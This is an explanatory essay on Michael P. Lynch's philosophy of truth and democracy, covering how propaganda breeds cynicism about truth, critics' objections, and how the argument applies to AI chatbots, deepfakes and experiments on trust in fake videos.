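# Michael P. Lynch on AI, Propaganda, Deepfakes and Cynicism about Truth

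## Why Lynch holds that democracy needs truth

Michael Patrick Lynch is an American philosopher at the University of Connecticut who writes about truth, democracy and digital technology. He argues that much propaganda succeeds even when few people believe it, because it leads people to stop caring what is true. Lynch came to politics from the more abstract question of what truth is. In *Truth as One and Many* (2009), he argues that truth is a role that different properties can play. A belief about a tree is true if it represents the tree as it is, while a moral belief is true if it continues to fit with the rest of what people have reason to believe as inquiry improves. His political concerns were already present in *True to Life* (2004), where he blamed growing cynicism about truth largely on confusion over what truth is, according to Penguin Random House's summary.

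His later books turn to technology and public life. *The Internet of Us* (2016), according to Lynch's *Books* page, argues that people have more information available than before but reason and understand less. *Know-It-All Society* (2019) is about the arrogance of political groups who think they have nothing to learn from outsiders. It won the George Orwell Award for honesty and clarity in public language. *On Truth in Politics* (2025) argues that democracy cannot survive without truth as a value. Lynch writes on his website that he now worries about how AI undermines human understanding, and that he is working on *Democracy as a Way of Life*, a book about the American philosopher John Dewey.

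Propaganda is communication designed to serve a political end by bypassing people's reasoning. It is often but not always false. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether spread deliberately or by honest mistake, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. A deepfake is realistic video, audio or imagery made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. All of these can damage democratic deliberation, in which citizens settle common questions by exchanging reasons that others can assess. Lynch also frequently uses the word "epistemic", which means related to knowledge, evidence and justified belief.

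### The argument from respect

In *Truth as a Democratic Value* (2021), Lynch finds something right in the obvious argument that democracy needs truth, but he does not base his own case on it. The argument is that voters need facts, because people who decide on policy, even indirectly, have to know something about the problem, the proposed solution and what the government is already doing. On this view, fake news and deepfakes, which Lynch mentions here in passing, do harm by leaving the public with fewer true beliefs.

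Lynch sees problems with treating true belief as a "primary social good". He takes the term from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it for things that every free citizen needs and a just state distributes fairly, such as income and basic liberties. A state cannot distribute beliefs as it does money. Many true beliefs also have no public value, such as those a person would gain by spending a week adding one to a number. And because citizens of a plural society disagree about who has the true beliefs, a government would have to take sides before distributing them.

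Lynch therefore starts from the pursuit of truth and works back to truth itself:

1. Democracy owes every citizen basic respect, the kind a person is due simply for being a person. It differs from the esteem that people earn by doing something well.
2. People are reasoners as well as moral agents. Respecting them includes *basic epistemic respect*, which means treating each of them as someone who can take part in giving and asking for reasons.
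3. A society that unfairly shuts citizens out of the means of finding things out denies them this respect.
4. Those means are *reliable social-epistemic practices*: public ways of working that aim at true belief and, over the long run, reach it more often than not. Replicating an experiment is one, and so is confirming a source independently.
5. Democracy must therefore protect such practices and give citizens fair access to them, for example through schooling for all, a free press and academic freedom. These practices are the primary social good that true belief could not be.
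6. Whatever is worth pursuing is worth valuing. If the pursuit of truth has political value, then so does truth.

The argument applies even when a government gets good results. A government of benevolent experts that made every decision correctly would still wrong its citizens if it kept them too ignorant to understand any of those decisions.

Lynch calls the final step "bootstrapping", and it is the part of the argument most open to objection. He compares it to climbing a mountain, where the climb can have value apart from whatever is at the top. But a climber may love the climb and care nothing for the summit, and a critic could likewise grant that citizens deserve schools and newspapers while denying that true belief has any further political value. Lynch (2024) gives the best answer in a later article, *Truth over Democracy or Democracy over Truth?*, where he argues that truth gives the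 exchange of reasons its point. If nobody cared whether a reason led toward the truth, offering one would only be a way of winning people over.

### The Twitbookians

Lynch illustrates what politics would look like in that condition with a thought experiment that appears in both the article and *On Truth in Politics*. The Twitbookians are an imaginary, politically busy people whose public talk follows a single rule, the Rule of Conformity, which is to say or post only what fits the commitments of one's political allies. In practice, they post what their friends will like and their opponents may well hate. They don't know they follow this rule, just as most speakers don't know the rules of their own grammar. They call their views sincere and true. They look things up, but only in sources that suit their side, because those earn approval, and they describe this as following the evidence. They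 will act on their commitments, but they are moved by what a claim signals about allegiance, which Lynch calls its political meaning, and by facts only when those happen to help signal allegiance.

The Twitbookians could not make political progress. Their opinions change when their camp's preferences change, and because they have no other standard, a new opinion could not be better than the old one. Nor could they respect one another as reasoners, because they never give opponents a reason to believe anything and can at best convert them by manipulation. They would also lack equality, which consists partly in giving everyone the same degree of that respect. Their political speech has come to work much as propaganda does, although nobody designed it to.

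In *Michael Lynch*, a critical review for 3:16 AM of Lynch's 2025 book, Walter Horn argues that people who don't care about truth could still have a democracy. He defines democracy as self-government by people whose equally weighted choices make policy, so a cruel or stupid people may govern itself cruelly or stupidly. He accuses Lynch of building deliberation, and with it a concern for truth, into the definition of democracy, and so making it too easy to conclude that democracy needs truth.

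Lynch concedes that the Twitbookians could hold elections, and he is willing to call that democracy in the formal sense. But he thinks they would lack democratic politics, which he defines as inclusive and respectful deliberation between free and equal persons about what society ought to do. Horn is right that elections alone do not require a concern for truth. His objection is weaker against the argument from respect, because a government that counts every vote equally but manipulates every voter still fails to treat those voters as people who can make up their own minds. Horn himself accepts that indifference to truth in politics can do a population deep, even irreparable, harm.

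### Power that can be wrong

Protest also depends on truth because people who tell a government that it is acting unjustly mean that it has made a mistake, not only that they dislike what it does. A mistake is possible only if there is something to be right or wrong about. In *Truth and Freedom* (2014), Lynch warns that people who give up the distinction between what is true and what passes for true also lose the means of criticising what passes for true. He recalls an unnamed adviser to President George W. Bush who told a journalist that America was now an empire and made its own reality, a claim that leaves anyone who accepts it with no grounds for objecting.

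Majority rule cannot take the place of truth. Suppose that a claim about what society should do were true exactly when most voters endorsed it, and that voters in a fair election chose a candidate who had promised to abolish the legislature and rule by decree. It would follow that society ought to abolish the legislature and be ruled by decree, and the losing side could not say that the voters were wrong. In work surveyed in *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy*, the philosopher Cheryl Misak makes the related argument that without objective truth, democrats have no argument against a fascist such as the German jurist Carl Schmitt.

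*On Truth in Politics* argues that citizens who no longer care about truth "stop speaking truth to power and instead speak power to power" (quoted in Shaliakhina, *Michael Patrick Lynch Warns*, 2026). Their objections to those in charge become shows of strength, weighed by numbers, money or noise, which favors the stronger side.

### Rawls and Rorty

Two of the most influential American political thinkers of the last century thought democracy could work with something less than truth. One of them, John Rawls, held that in a society of many religions and philosophies, politics should rest on principles that all reasonable citizens can accept. He called his own theory of justice reasonable rather than true, because calling it true would have drawn him into disputes that free people never settle.

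The 2021 chapter suggests a reply to Rawls that concedes much to him. Lynch agrees that a government in a plural society cannot decide whose beliefs are true and distribute those. It can protect ways of finding out that believers and atheists may both use. This works only while citizens broadly agree on which ways are reliable, and Lynch fears that they no longer do. He adds that even the mistaken impression that this agreement has gone is enough to breed distrust of experts. Lynch has therefore moved the problem of disagreement that troubled Rawls from beliefs to ways of finding out, more than he has solved it. Rawls may also disagree with Lynch less than he first appears to. He wrote that the concept of truth does apply to history and to the working of institutions, and he can be read as keeping silent about the truth of his own theory while leaving citizens free to argue about truth.

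Richard Rorty, a pragmatist, went further. Pragmatists explain ideas by the difference they make in practice, and Rorty held that if people take care of freedom, truth will take care of itself. He thought a liberal society should protect open debate and be content to call whatever comes out of it "true". His main argument was that people cannot aim for something they would not recognise if they reached it. They can tell when objections to a belief have run out, but they have no further test for whether it is true. He also distrusted appeals to truth because, since Plato, rulers have claimed superior knowledge to justify their rule.

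Lynch accepts the history but rejects the inference. Some people know more than others, but that does not by itself entitle them to give orders, and citizens will rightly dispute who knows best. On whether truth can be a target, he answers that agreement is no easier to recognise, because what looks like consensus may be submission to people with guns. People can also aim at things indirectly. Nobody becomes happy just by setting out to be happy, but people can look for satisfying work and good relationships, and inquirers pursue truth in the same way by looking for evidence. His most telling reply is to Rorty's advice to stay alert to objections that nobody has yet raised. Lynch says, in effect, that there is no reason to do this unless some of those objections might be right.

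Lynch also argues that circumstances have changed. "Truth can't take care of itself", he writes in the 2025 book, while conspiracy theories and denial run rampant, and Shaliakhina adds that Rorty was writing before social media and AI. This argument is weaker, because a follower of Rorty could reply that a debate flooded with propaganda is not free and open, so people have failed to take care of freedom. Rorty was not indifferent to lying either. According to Stanford Law School's *Rorty And Post-Post-Truth*, he distinguished the philosophers' notion of truth from a public concern with truthfulness. The remaining dispute is whether freedom and honesty are enough without truth as an aim. The Twitbookians help Lynch here, because they speak freely and mean what they say.

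### How a political claim can be true

Lynch therefore has to explain what makes a political claim true. In his strict sense, a political claim is a claim about what society should do, for example that Western countries should take in large numbers of refugees. Such a claim does not match the world the way a road map matches the roads. In an essay for the University of Connecticut's *Speaking Truth*, he also rejects the idea that it is true if it fits a story some group agrees on, since any story can be made consistent if its tellers are willing to say enough wild things. White supremacists may have a consistent account of what they value, but it relies on assertions about race and intelligence that are false as a matter of measurable fact.

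*On Truth in Politics* develops the point using the word "concordance", which comes from Charles Sanders Peirce, an early American pragmatist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, Peirce defined truth in 1901 as the "concordance" of a statement with the ideal limit toward which endless investigation would bring scientific belief. Rorty objected, in a dialogue in Partisan Review (1997), that "ideal" is just as fishy a term as "corresponds". For Lynch, a political claim is true when it belongs to a vision of social life that is coherent and also agrees with the facts outside politics, such as those about climate and disease.

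The philosopher Jeremy Wyatt, a past co-author of Lynch's, set out the full definition in a conference talk, *The elusiveness of concordance* (2026). A reason *coheres* with a body of warranted beliefs if adding it makes that body better on balance, for example more consistent or better at explaining and predicting. A claim is *supercoherent* if there are coherent reasons for it that remain coherent and undefeated at every later stage of inquiry. It is *concordant* if the reasons for it are supercoherent and also true; the truth requirement rules out coherent fantasies.

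Wyatt objects that nobody could use concordance to find out which political claims are true. Checking a claim means checking the reasons for it, and some of those will be political. To see whether a political reason is consistent with other beliefs, one has to ask whether they could all be true together. But for a political reason, being true means being concordant, so the inquirer must check another set of reasons, and so on. Wyatt would rather say only that the claim that a country should admit refugees is true if and only if it should admit them. The regress is a serious problem for concordance as a test of truth, but less of a problem for concordance as an account of what makes a claim true, which is what Lynch offers. Still, an account that gives inquirers no guidance is less useful to Lynch, who wants citizens to pursue truth.

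Wyatt wants a thinner theory of truth, and Horn thinks that political claims are true or false in the same way as claims about the weather, but both hold that political claims can be true. Lynch's argument about propaganda depends more on this shared view than on the dispute. He needs it for his account of cynicism, the attitude that it is pointless to ask what is true in politics because everyone lies or nobody can tell. If no political claim could be true, the cynic would be right about every question of what society ought to do, and a propagandist who persuaded people to stop asking such questions would have taken nothing from them. Whether a recording is genuine has an answer on any theory of political truth, so cynicism about recordings would be a mistake even if concordance failed. But citizens mostly want to know whether a recording is genuine so that they can judge the person in it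 or decide how to vote, and they would have much less reason to care if no judgment could be better than another.

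## Propaganda that works without being believed

Lynch first explained how propaganda leads people to stop asking what is true in newspaper pieces and interviews in 2016, and he has returned to the subject in later essays and in *On Truth in Politics*. He does not set the argument out in numbered steps, but his texts together support this version:

1. Political falsehoods that are very numerous, that contradict one another or that openly defy the evidence make it costly to sort true from false, or make the effort look pointless.
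2. Many people respond by dropping the question of what is true, not by believing the falsehoods.
3. People who have dropped that question no longer use facts to criticise those in power.
4. Escaping such criticism is a large part of what political propaganda is for.
5. So propaganda can succeed even when few people believe it.

The conclusion is only about what propaganda can do, and Lynch accepts that many people believe political falsehoods. The second premise is the hardest to establish, because people who have stopped caring about a question may behave much like people who have quietly made up their minds.

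### The shell game

In his November 2016 New York Times column *Fake News and the Internet Shell Game*, Lynch distinguishes lying from deceiving. A person lies by saying what they believe to be false in order to deceive. The lie may fail to deceive because the listener doubts it or because it happens to be true. People can also deceive without lying, for example by keeping silent at the right moment. Lynch also holds that deception can happen without anyone coming to believe something false.

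Lynch's example is the shell game, in which a con man puts a coin under one of three shells, moves them around and invites a passer-by to pick the right one. Sleight of hand leaves the player with no idea where the coin is, so the player guesses. The player need not have a false belief about the coin, but Lynch still counts this as deception, because the trick has kept the player from believing something true. He thinks much online propaganda works like this. The people who spread it often don't care whether most readers believe it, as long as readers are too confused to know what is true. One example is the story that Hillary Clinton was behind the death of a federal agent. Some readers believed it, but Lynch thinks that many more neither believed nor disbelieved it, so that it became "one more unsettled question". He gives no figures for either group.

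The column also suggests why sorting true from false now takes more effort. A person who heard that NASA had faked the Moon landing could once dismiss the claim by reasoning that, if it were true, independent news sources would have reported it. That was an easy and fairly good test while editors decided what reached the public. It works badly online, where people have often already seen the claim, or something close to it, on a site that suits their views.

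The shell game explains confusion better than indifference, since a player who has bet money still wants to know where the coin is. Lynch needs a further step. In the column, he says that people who face so much conflicting information tend to decide that everything is biased, "so why try?" He cites Eric Tucker, who tweeted a photograph of buses in Austin, Texas, that he thought were carrying protesters against Donald Trump's election. The tweet went viral, and Tucker later said he was too busy to check everything he posted. But Tucker posted the photograph because he believed his explanation of it. His case shows that people can hold a false belief while being careless about evidence, which is not quite what the second premise describes.

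Lynch put the point differently the following month. In a remark on the University of Connecticut's *Michael P. Lynch, Ph.D* profile page, he said that an alarming number of people are credulous, but that the wider problem is that fake news gets people "not to believe real things". Harris, in *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology* (2024), gives an extreme example of this loss of trust in true reports from before the internet. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, went on fighting the Second World War on a Philippine island for almost thirty years after it ended. His training had taught him to expect faked messages, so he dismissed newspapers, family photographs and his brother's voice as enemy tricks. But Onoda had not given up on truth. He cared a great deal about whether the war was over, and his suspicion protected his false belief that it was not. Distrust of good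 evidence can therefore lead to conviction as well as to apathy.

*The Disturbing Power of Information Pollution*, Lynch's 2019 essay for the MIT Press Reader, gives the fullest account of how confusion turns into indifference. He uses "information pollution" for things such as fake news, propaganda, false political advertising and false statements at official briefings. He argues that people can find confirmation online for almost anything and know that their opponents can too. From this they may conclude that objectivity is a "dead value". Lynch thinks this confuses the difficulty of being certain with the absence of any truth to find. But the mistake is comfortable, because nobody has to give up a view they like if no view is truer than any other.

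The people Lynch describes in 2019 can drop the question of truth without becoming tired or silent. They may still voice their opinions loudly but no longer treat evidence as a reason to change them.

### The inauguration crowd

In January 2017 President Trump's spokesperson claimed that the inauguration had drawn the biggest crowd of any president's. Photographs and witnesses showed otherwise, but the White House stood by the claim, and some people alleged that the photographs were doctored. The shell game does not fit this case well, because anyone who looked at the pictures could see that the claim was false.

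In his 2021 chapter, Lynch gives a separate explanation for such "bald-faced" lies, meaning assertions that almost anyone can see are false from evidence directly available to them. He imagines a football player who runs far out of bounds, hears the whistle and insists that he is still in play. The player is showing contempt for the referee and the rules. He is serious, though he fools no one. In an ordinary game the referee would send him off, but if he owns the field he may be able to make the game continue. His fans, who saw him step out, cheer him on and say that nobody can trust the video. The other team may then start to ignore the rules too. A political leader who denies an obvious fact shows the same contempt for the rules by which journalists, courts and scientists find things out. In the 2025 book, Shaliakhina reports, Lynch calls the systematic use of such falsehoods to demonstrate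 strength the "grand, shameless lie".

The crowd claim therefore supports the first premise in an unusual way, because the truth was easy to find out but insisting on it achieved little. When an official loses an argument about a photograph and suffers no consequences, citizens who are watching have some reason to conclude that facts make no difference.

Lynch also discusses a study in which the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed 700 Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Trump's inaugurations and asked which photograph had more people in it. Trump supporters were six times more likely than Clinton supporters or nonvoters to choose the emptier one. Schaffner and Luks suggest that some of them were expressing their political identity rather than reporting what they saw, and Lynch finds this more likely than sincere error. His reading is reasonable,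 because the answer was visible in the photographs. But a person's choice of photograph is not enough to establish what they believed, and knowingly giving a pollster a wrong answer is weak evidence that someone has stopped caring about truth in general.

A shameless lie can also silence critics who still care about truth. In *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency*, Hyska points out that some propaganda is evidence of the speaker's power, or of the danger and futility of opposing it, and that it is rational to take this evidence seriously. A civil servant who hears a superior repeat an obvious falsehood may learn a good deal about what happens to people who object, even without learning anything about the crowd. Hyska's alternative account, which draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, is that propaganda characteristically creates or destroys groups' ability to act together.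 If this is right, propaganda can end criticism without changing anyone's attitude to truth. Lynch's conclusion would still hold, but in such cases fear or isolation would explain it better than indifference.

### Lies, bullshit and political meaning

Shameless lies are one of four kinds of political speech that people easily confuse. Another is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", in which the speaker does not care whether the words are true.

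| Kind of speech | What the speaker is doing | Does it depend on belief? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie meant to deceive | Trying to get people to accept a falsehood | Yes | A false story that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump |
| Bullshit | Trying to make an impression, whether or not the words are true | People must accept the impression, but not necessarily the words | A confident answer from a politician who knows nothing about the subject |
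| A shameless lie | Displaying the power to defy obvious evidence | No | The inauguration crowd claim |
| Content shared for its political meaning | Showing which side they are on | No | A meme that mocks the other party |

Hannon's *The Politics of Post-Truth*, an article in *Critical Review*, quotes Frankfurt's description of the bullshitter as someone who "does not care whether the things he says describe reality correctly". Frankfurt thought that democracies encourage bullshit by expecting citizens to have opinions about everything. His account of bullshit is close to Lynch's argument, but it concerns the attitude of the speaker rather than the audience. A skilled propagandist may care very much about the truth, because it is hard to hide a fact without knowing it. Shameless liars are not indifferent to the truth either, since their show of power depends on the claim being plainly false.

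Someone who shares a meme or slogan for its political meaning may never have asked whether it is true. Shaliakhina reports that Lynch calls this performative politics and gives the example of the American activist Chris Rufo's use of the term "critical race theory". The term originally referred to an academic approach that examines racism in law and social structures, but Rufo helped turn it into a slogan that signals which side a speaker is on.

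Hannon also thinks that people make some political claims only to express an attitude. He cites a finding that one in seven Americans say Obama is the antichrist, and suggests that many of them are just booing the Democrats. But he adds that such cheering and booing usually reflects sincere convictions. Someone may call Obama the antichrist without believing it and still believe, after some thought, that his health policy was a mistake. Lynch's second premise requires that people no longer care what is true in politics, but sharing content for its political meaning shows only that they don't care whether that particular statement is true.

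### Exclusion and the online environment

*On Truth in Politics* describes another threat, which Lynch calls epistemic colonization. It happens when a society excludes some groups' experience from what it counts as knowledge. According to Shaliakhina, Lynch's examples are bans on teaching the history of racism and disregard for what poor communities say. This too can work without anyone believing a lie, since a school can keep pupils ignorant of segregation without telling them anything false about it.

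Exclusion removes evidence, whereas information pollution buries it under falsehoods. Exclusion could still lead to cynicism, although this is an inference from Lynch's view and Shaliakhina does not attribute it to him. People whose testimony never counts have good reason to suspect that "knowledge" is whatever powerful people endorse. Their distrust would be partly justified, unlike that of someone who has merely read too many conflicting posts.

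Lynch has also written about online propaganda with the philosopher Eric Berg, whose doctorate he supervised. Lynch (2024) lists their joint chapter, *The Epistemic Harms of Cyberprop*, on his CV, and Berg (2025) still listed it as forthcoming in October 2025. The closest guide to its subject is the abstract of Berg's dissertation, *Hacking Reality*, though the chapter's argument may differ. In the abstract, Berg (2024) treats propaganda as a way of manipulating what audiences expect from successful communication, rather than as a collection of individual messages with certain features. He also argues that social media platforms and their automated recommendations force users into problematic epistemic states. This approach would support Lynch's first premise, because if the harm comes from the whole environment, a researcher who measures how many people believe one false post could miss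 most of it.

### An aim or only an effect

Arendt connected propaganda with the loss of truth in a similar way long before social media. In *Truth and Politics*, she observed that people have always regarded lies as necessary tools of statesmen as well as demagogues, so lying alone could not explain what was new about totalitarian movements. Robin (2018), in *On Lying and Politics*, quotes her line from *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that totalitarian rulers are best served by people who no longer distinguish fact from fiction, rather than by committed Nazis or communists. Lynch's 2021 chapter quotes another passage, in which Arendt says that mass leaders show extreme contempt for facts before they take power, because they think facts depend on who has the power to fabricate them.

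The philosopher Lee McIntyre makes a stronger claim about intention in an interview for The Creative Process' *On Disinformation*. He says that the goal of disinformation is not simply to make people believe a falsehood but "to demoralize you into giving up on the idea of truth". He cites Arendt in support, but as he paraphrases her, she described the loss of people's critical faculties as a consequence of constant lying, not necessarily its goal. Lynch's position in 2016 is between the two. He says that propagandists often don't care whether people believe them and need only cause confusion, which is still a claim about what they want.

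Much of Lynch's own evidence suggests that public cynicism arises without anyone intending it. *Fake News and the Internet Shell Game* blames false stories partly on profiteers who wanted clicks, and describes a cycle in which deception spreads although few people are deliberately lying. Cynicism is useful to authoritarians, but that does not show that they set out to produce it. Showing that anyone did would require evidence of that person's plans, such as internal documents or testimony.

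The argument doesn't need that evidence, but it does need to assume that propagandists have some aim, because propaganda cannot succeed unless its makers wanted something. The best reply is that they usually want to win or keep power, and that belief is only one means to it. A government that denies a massacre would probably like citizens to believe the denial. But if they conclude that nobody will ever know what happened, the government still escapes blame as it wanted, whether or not anyone planned that reaction.

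### Have people really stopped caring?

Lynch's own later writing gives evidence that many people do believe propaganda. His Boston Review essay *The Value of Truth* (2021), excerpted on the University of Connecticut profile page, says that millions of voters believe that the 2020 election was stolen, that vaccines are dangerous and that child predators rule the world from the basement of a pizza parlor. Some of them act on these beliefs. Harris describes Edgar Maddison Welch, who took a gun to a Washington pizzeria in December 2016 because he was convinced that politicians were trafficking children there. Someone who had given up on truth would not have gone to rescue them.

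Lynch can reply that a falsehood may lead a few people to believe it and act, while making many others a little less sure of everything, so that they do nothing to stop the few. This is plausible, but research on misinformation only partly supports it. *How online misinformation works* (2025) reviews evidence that a small minority of users consume and share most online misinformation, that people are generally good at telling fake news from real news, and that it is unclear whether exposure causes false beliefs. If false belief is a less common result than many feared, Lynch has reason to look for other effects. But if most people can tell fake news from real news, sorting true from false is easier than his first premise assumes.

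Harris argues that even if few people see or believe much misinformation, thinking it is everywhere can make them distrust accurate reports. But he adds that exaggerated warnings about misinformation can have the same effect. So if Lynch is right about cynicism, people trying to prevent it may be causing some of it.

Another problem is that political distrust is often partisan. Many Americans who dismiss CNN trust Fox News, and vice versa. In his 2021 chapter, Lynch argues that this distrust tends to spread. Each side rejects the other's experts, until people start to think that there are no real experts on a question and no reliable way to settle it. He offers little evidence that people reach this conclusion, and someone who thinks that only the other side's experts are frauds doesn't need to reach it.

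His better reply is that partisan distrust may be enough. A leader does not need everyone to stop caring about facts if the leader's own supporters, whose backing the leader depends on, ignore unwelcome ones. But this reply changes the argument. Such supporters think they already know what is true, rather than having dropped the question, and Lynch's chapter treats this as a separate problem, intellectual arrogance. The third premise would then be that people no longer use facts to criticise *their own side*, which is easier to defend than the original but describes partisanship more than cynicism.

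Hannon challenges the claim that there is an epistemic crisis and names Lynch among the people who make it. He argues that people have not given up on truth, since even flat-earthers think it is *true* that the earth is flat. Most voters sincerely believe their political views, and many find them so obvious that they cannot understand why anyone disagrees. He also doubts that facts ever ruled politics. He thinks people often disagree because policy is complicated or they rely on different sources, rather than because one side doesn't care about truth.

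Part of this criticism does not apply to Lynch, who does not claim that people have lost the concept of truth. The Twitbookians also call their views true. A person can be sincere and still show the indifference that worries Lynch, by holding a belief and never letting evidence count against it. Hannon himself describes something very close to Lynch's mechanism when he allows that people who live among shameless liars may stop being shocked by dishonesty, lose track of whom to trust and "give up on seeking truth in favor of believing what is comfortable".

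Hannon's point about sincerity, however, means that Lynch has to say what would show that a person cares about truth, if neither sincere belief nor a habit of citing evidence does. Researchers could look at two things the inauguration study did not test: whether people check claims that help their own side as carefully as claims that hurt it, and whether they answer factual questions differently when they are paid for correct answers.

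Hannon's moral objection is harder for Lynch to answer. Telling fellow citizens that they no longer care about truth dismisses what they say before hearing it, and Hannon fears that this deepens partisan dislike. By Lynch's own standard, it could also deny them basic epistemic respect. Lynch mostly avoids this in his 2016 column, because he blames a confusing environment and asks "who among us has not shared posts without fact-checking them?" The objection applies more strongly to the 2021 chapter, where he says that intellectual arrogance exists across the political spectrum but that the far Right currently embodies it most. He may be right, but he would need to show it with evidence that people on the Right could check for themselves.

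## How the argument applies to deepfakes and chatbots

Lynch has said much less about deepfakes than about lies and fake news, and most of his recent remarks on AI concern chatbots. On 22 May 2024, NBC Connecticut interviewed him while warning voters about AI-generated election images, after a bill to regulate them had stalled. "Generative AI is great at making up things," he said, a remark the University of Connecticut quotes on his profile page. He was describing what the technology can do, not how people react to it. The idea that deepfakes make people cynical about truth has to be inferred from his general argument, and it needs separate evidence.

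### Chatbots and epistemic agency

Lynch spoke at more length about chatbots in "AI, Rights, and Epistemic Agency", a talk at his university on 9 October 2025. Epistemic agency is a person's capacity to form beliefs by weighing reasons and to answer for those beliefs. According to the summary in the University of Connecticut Humanities Institute's podcast series *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About AI?* (2025), Lynch thinks the most pressing question about the spread of AI is how chatbots will affect this capacity as they become part of social life. He connects epistemic agency with human rights, which he bases on people's power to make life plans, take on projects and decide for themselves.

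A tool can extend epistemic agency, as a telescope does for an astronomer, but Lynch thinks the matter becomes far more complicated once chatbots are more than tools of this kind. Murray (2025), in *AI Across the Atlantic*, quotes his conclusion about AI: "We know more facts; but we understand less." Lynch said that AI can help people know more about the world faster than ever, but that they become less reflective and creative the more they rely on it to work things out for them.

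Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether a proposed tax would raise rents and gets a correct answer. The voter now has a true belief, but if they don't know why the tax would raise rents, they can't say what would change the answer or reply to a neighbor who disagrees. The worry is older than chatbots. Lynch's 2025 remark is close to the subtitle of *The Internet of Us*, and in a 2014 article he imagined people with smartphone functions wired into their brains and asked how this would affect knowledge and understanding.

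In May 2026 the Humanities Institute released a discussion in which Lynch and two colleagues considered whether a chatbot can care about a person. The organisers said that over 30% of AI users turn to chatbots for therapy or companionship. If so, many people have a reason other than accuracy to trust a chatbot.

### How fakes could lead to cynicism

AI makes it easy to produce propaganda in large quantities. The philosophers Michał Klincewicz and Mark Alfano and the computational social scientist Amir Ebrahimi Fard call the result "slopaganda", a blend of propaganda and "slop", the common name for low-quality AI content. The political theorist and former Canadian party leader Michael Ignatieff (2026) describes how little work a plausible text now takes. In *Democracy, AI and Cognitive Surrender*, he recounts that he gave Microsoft's Copilot only his name, a lecture title, a city and a time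 limit, and 90 seconds later had a full lecture that imitated his views.

Chatbots also make text so easy to produce that one propagandist can argue several sides at once. Government Technology's *Conn. Educators, Officials Fear Tech-Enabled Disinformation* describes an Iranian operation, disclosed by OpenAI in 2024, that used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites posing as progressive and conservative news outlets. Lynch's first premise is about this kind of material, numerous falsehoods that contradict one another. But such articles can make people cynical only if people read them, and producing them does not guarantee readers.

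Fake recordings weaken video and audio as evidence, which fake articles do not. People usually decide whether to believe a report partly by how much they trust the person making it. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor points out in UC Irvine's *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that some evidence is strong enough to override this, and that video and audio have been such evidence for decades. A voter who distrusted every newspaper could still watch a politician take a bribe. Once convincing fakes circulate among real recordings, the voter has to ask who is vouching for the video, and in a divided country, whether the voter trusts that person will often depend on party.

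Mackenzie Lockhart, a political scientist at Yale, doubts that this is entirely new. He told Government Technology that fifty years ago, someone could claim the president had said something and the listener had no way to check. Voters were often misinformed, and democracy carried on. Lockhart still finds the prospect of indistinguishable fakes frightening. Most political claims have indeed never come with a recording, but the recordings that did exist could settle some disputes between people who trusted different sources, and deepfakes may reopen these disputes.

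Politicians can then exploit the existence of fakes. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) named this the *liar's dividend*. When people know that fakes are common, a guilty person can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake. The politician can do this without making a deepfake, or even convincing voters that the recording is one, since it may be enough to leave them unsure.

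Lynch's argument depends most on the last step, from being unsure to no longer caring. He described it in 2016, when he told Voice of America that "mass confusion about the importance of things like truth" follows deception. Barth Keck, who has taught media literacy at a Connecticut high school for almost 30 years, told Government Technology that his students have become less able to tell fact from fiction and less interested in doing so. This matches Lynch's prediction, but it is one teacher's impression, and Keck blames personalized social media feeds more than AI. People can also respond sensibly to widespread fakes by ignoring unsourced videos and relying on a few outlets with good records.

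### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York to face charges. Within hours, people on several platforms were sharing a picture of him between two American drug enforcement agents. Wired tested the picture with SynthID, a Google tool that looks for a hidden watermark in images made with the company's AI, and concluded that it was probably fake (*Disinformation Floods Social Media After Nicolás Maduro's Capture*, 2026). Other users posted old videos as if they showed that day's events. The same day, President Trump posted a photograph of Maduro in custody on an American warship, blindfolded and in a tracksuit.

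The invented picture and Trump's photograph both supported the true conclusion that the United States was holding Maduro. A researcher who counted false beliefs would therefore have found little harm in the fake. On Lynch's view, it could still have done harm, because someone who shared it and then learned it was fake might trust the next picture less, even if that one was authentic. The old videos, which involved no AI, could have had the same effect.

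But the case is weak evidence of cynicism. The main question had a clear answer within hours, and governments and news organisations around the world confirmed it. The fakes mostly confused people about details, such as what the arrest had looked like. Fakes would matter more if a recording were the only evidence of an event and the government denied that the event had happened, as it might with a killing in a prison.

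### Experiments on deepfakes and trust

In the earliest well-known deepfake experiment, reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) used a 2018 video in which the comedian Jordan Peele made Barack Obama appear to insult Donald Trump. They showed about 2,000 people in Britain either one of two short clips that did not reveal the trick or a longer version that did. When asked whether Obama had ever used those words about Trump, about one in six people wrongly said yes and about a third were unsure. Uncertainty was more common among those who had seen the short clips, and Vaccari and Chadwick found that it reduced trust in news on social media.

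In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, the researchers later suggested a possible spiral in which fakes create uncertainty, which leads to distrust and then cynicism, and cynical people take less care over what they share. This is close to Lynch's account, but the experiment tested only the beginning of the spiral. The researchers assigned the videos at random but could not do the same with uncertainty, so people who were already suspicious of news may have been more likely to answer that they didn't know. People who trust social media less after seeing a deepfake may also have learned something true about it.

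A larger American study found more outright deception. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from the autumn of 2020 with 5,724 respondents. In the first, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed. Some saw an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text or a skit by an impersonator. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it but was no more deceptive than the same story in other forms.

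In the second experiment, participants tried to tell real political videos from deepfakes. Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at spotting the fakes but differed widely over the authentic clips. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, told WashU that people are more likely to doubt a scandal that reflects badly on their own party, "regardless of the supporting evidence". This supports Lynch's worry that people will dismiss real footage, but participants did so selectively, which again looks more like partisanship than a general loss of interest in truth.

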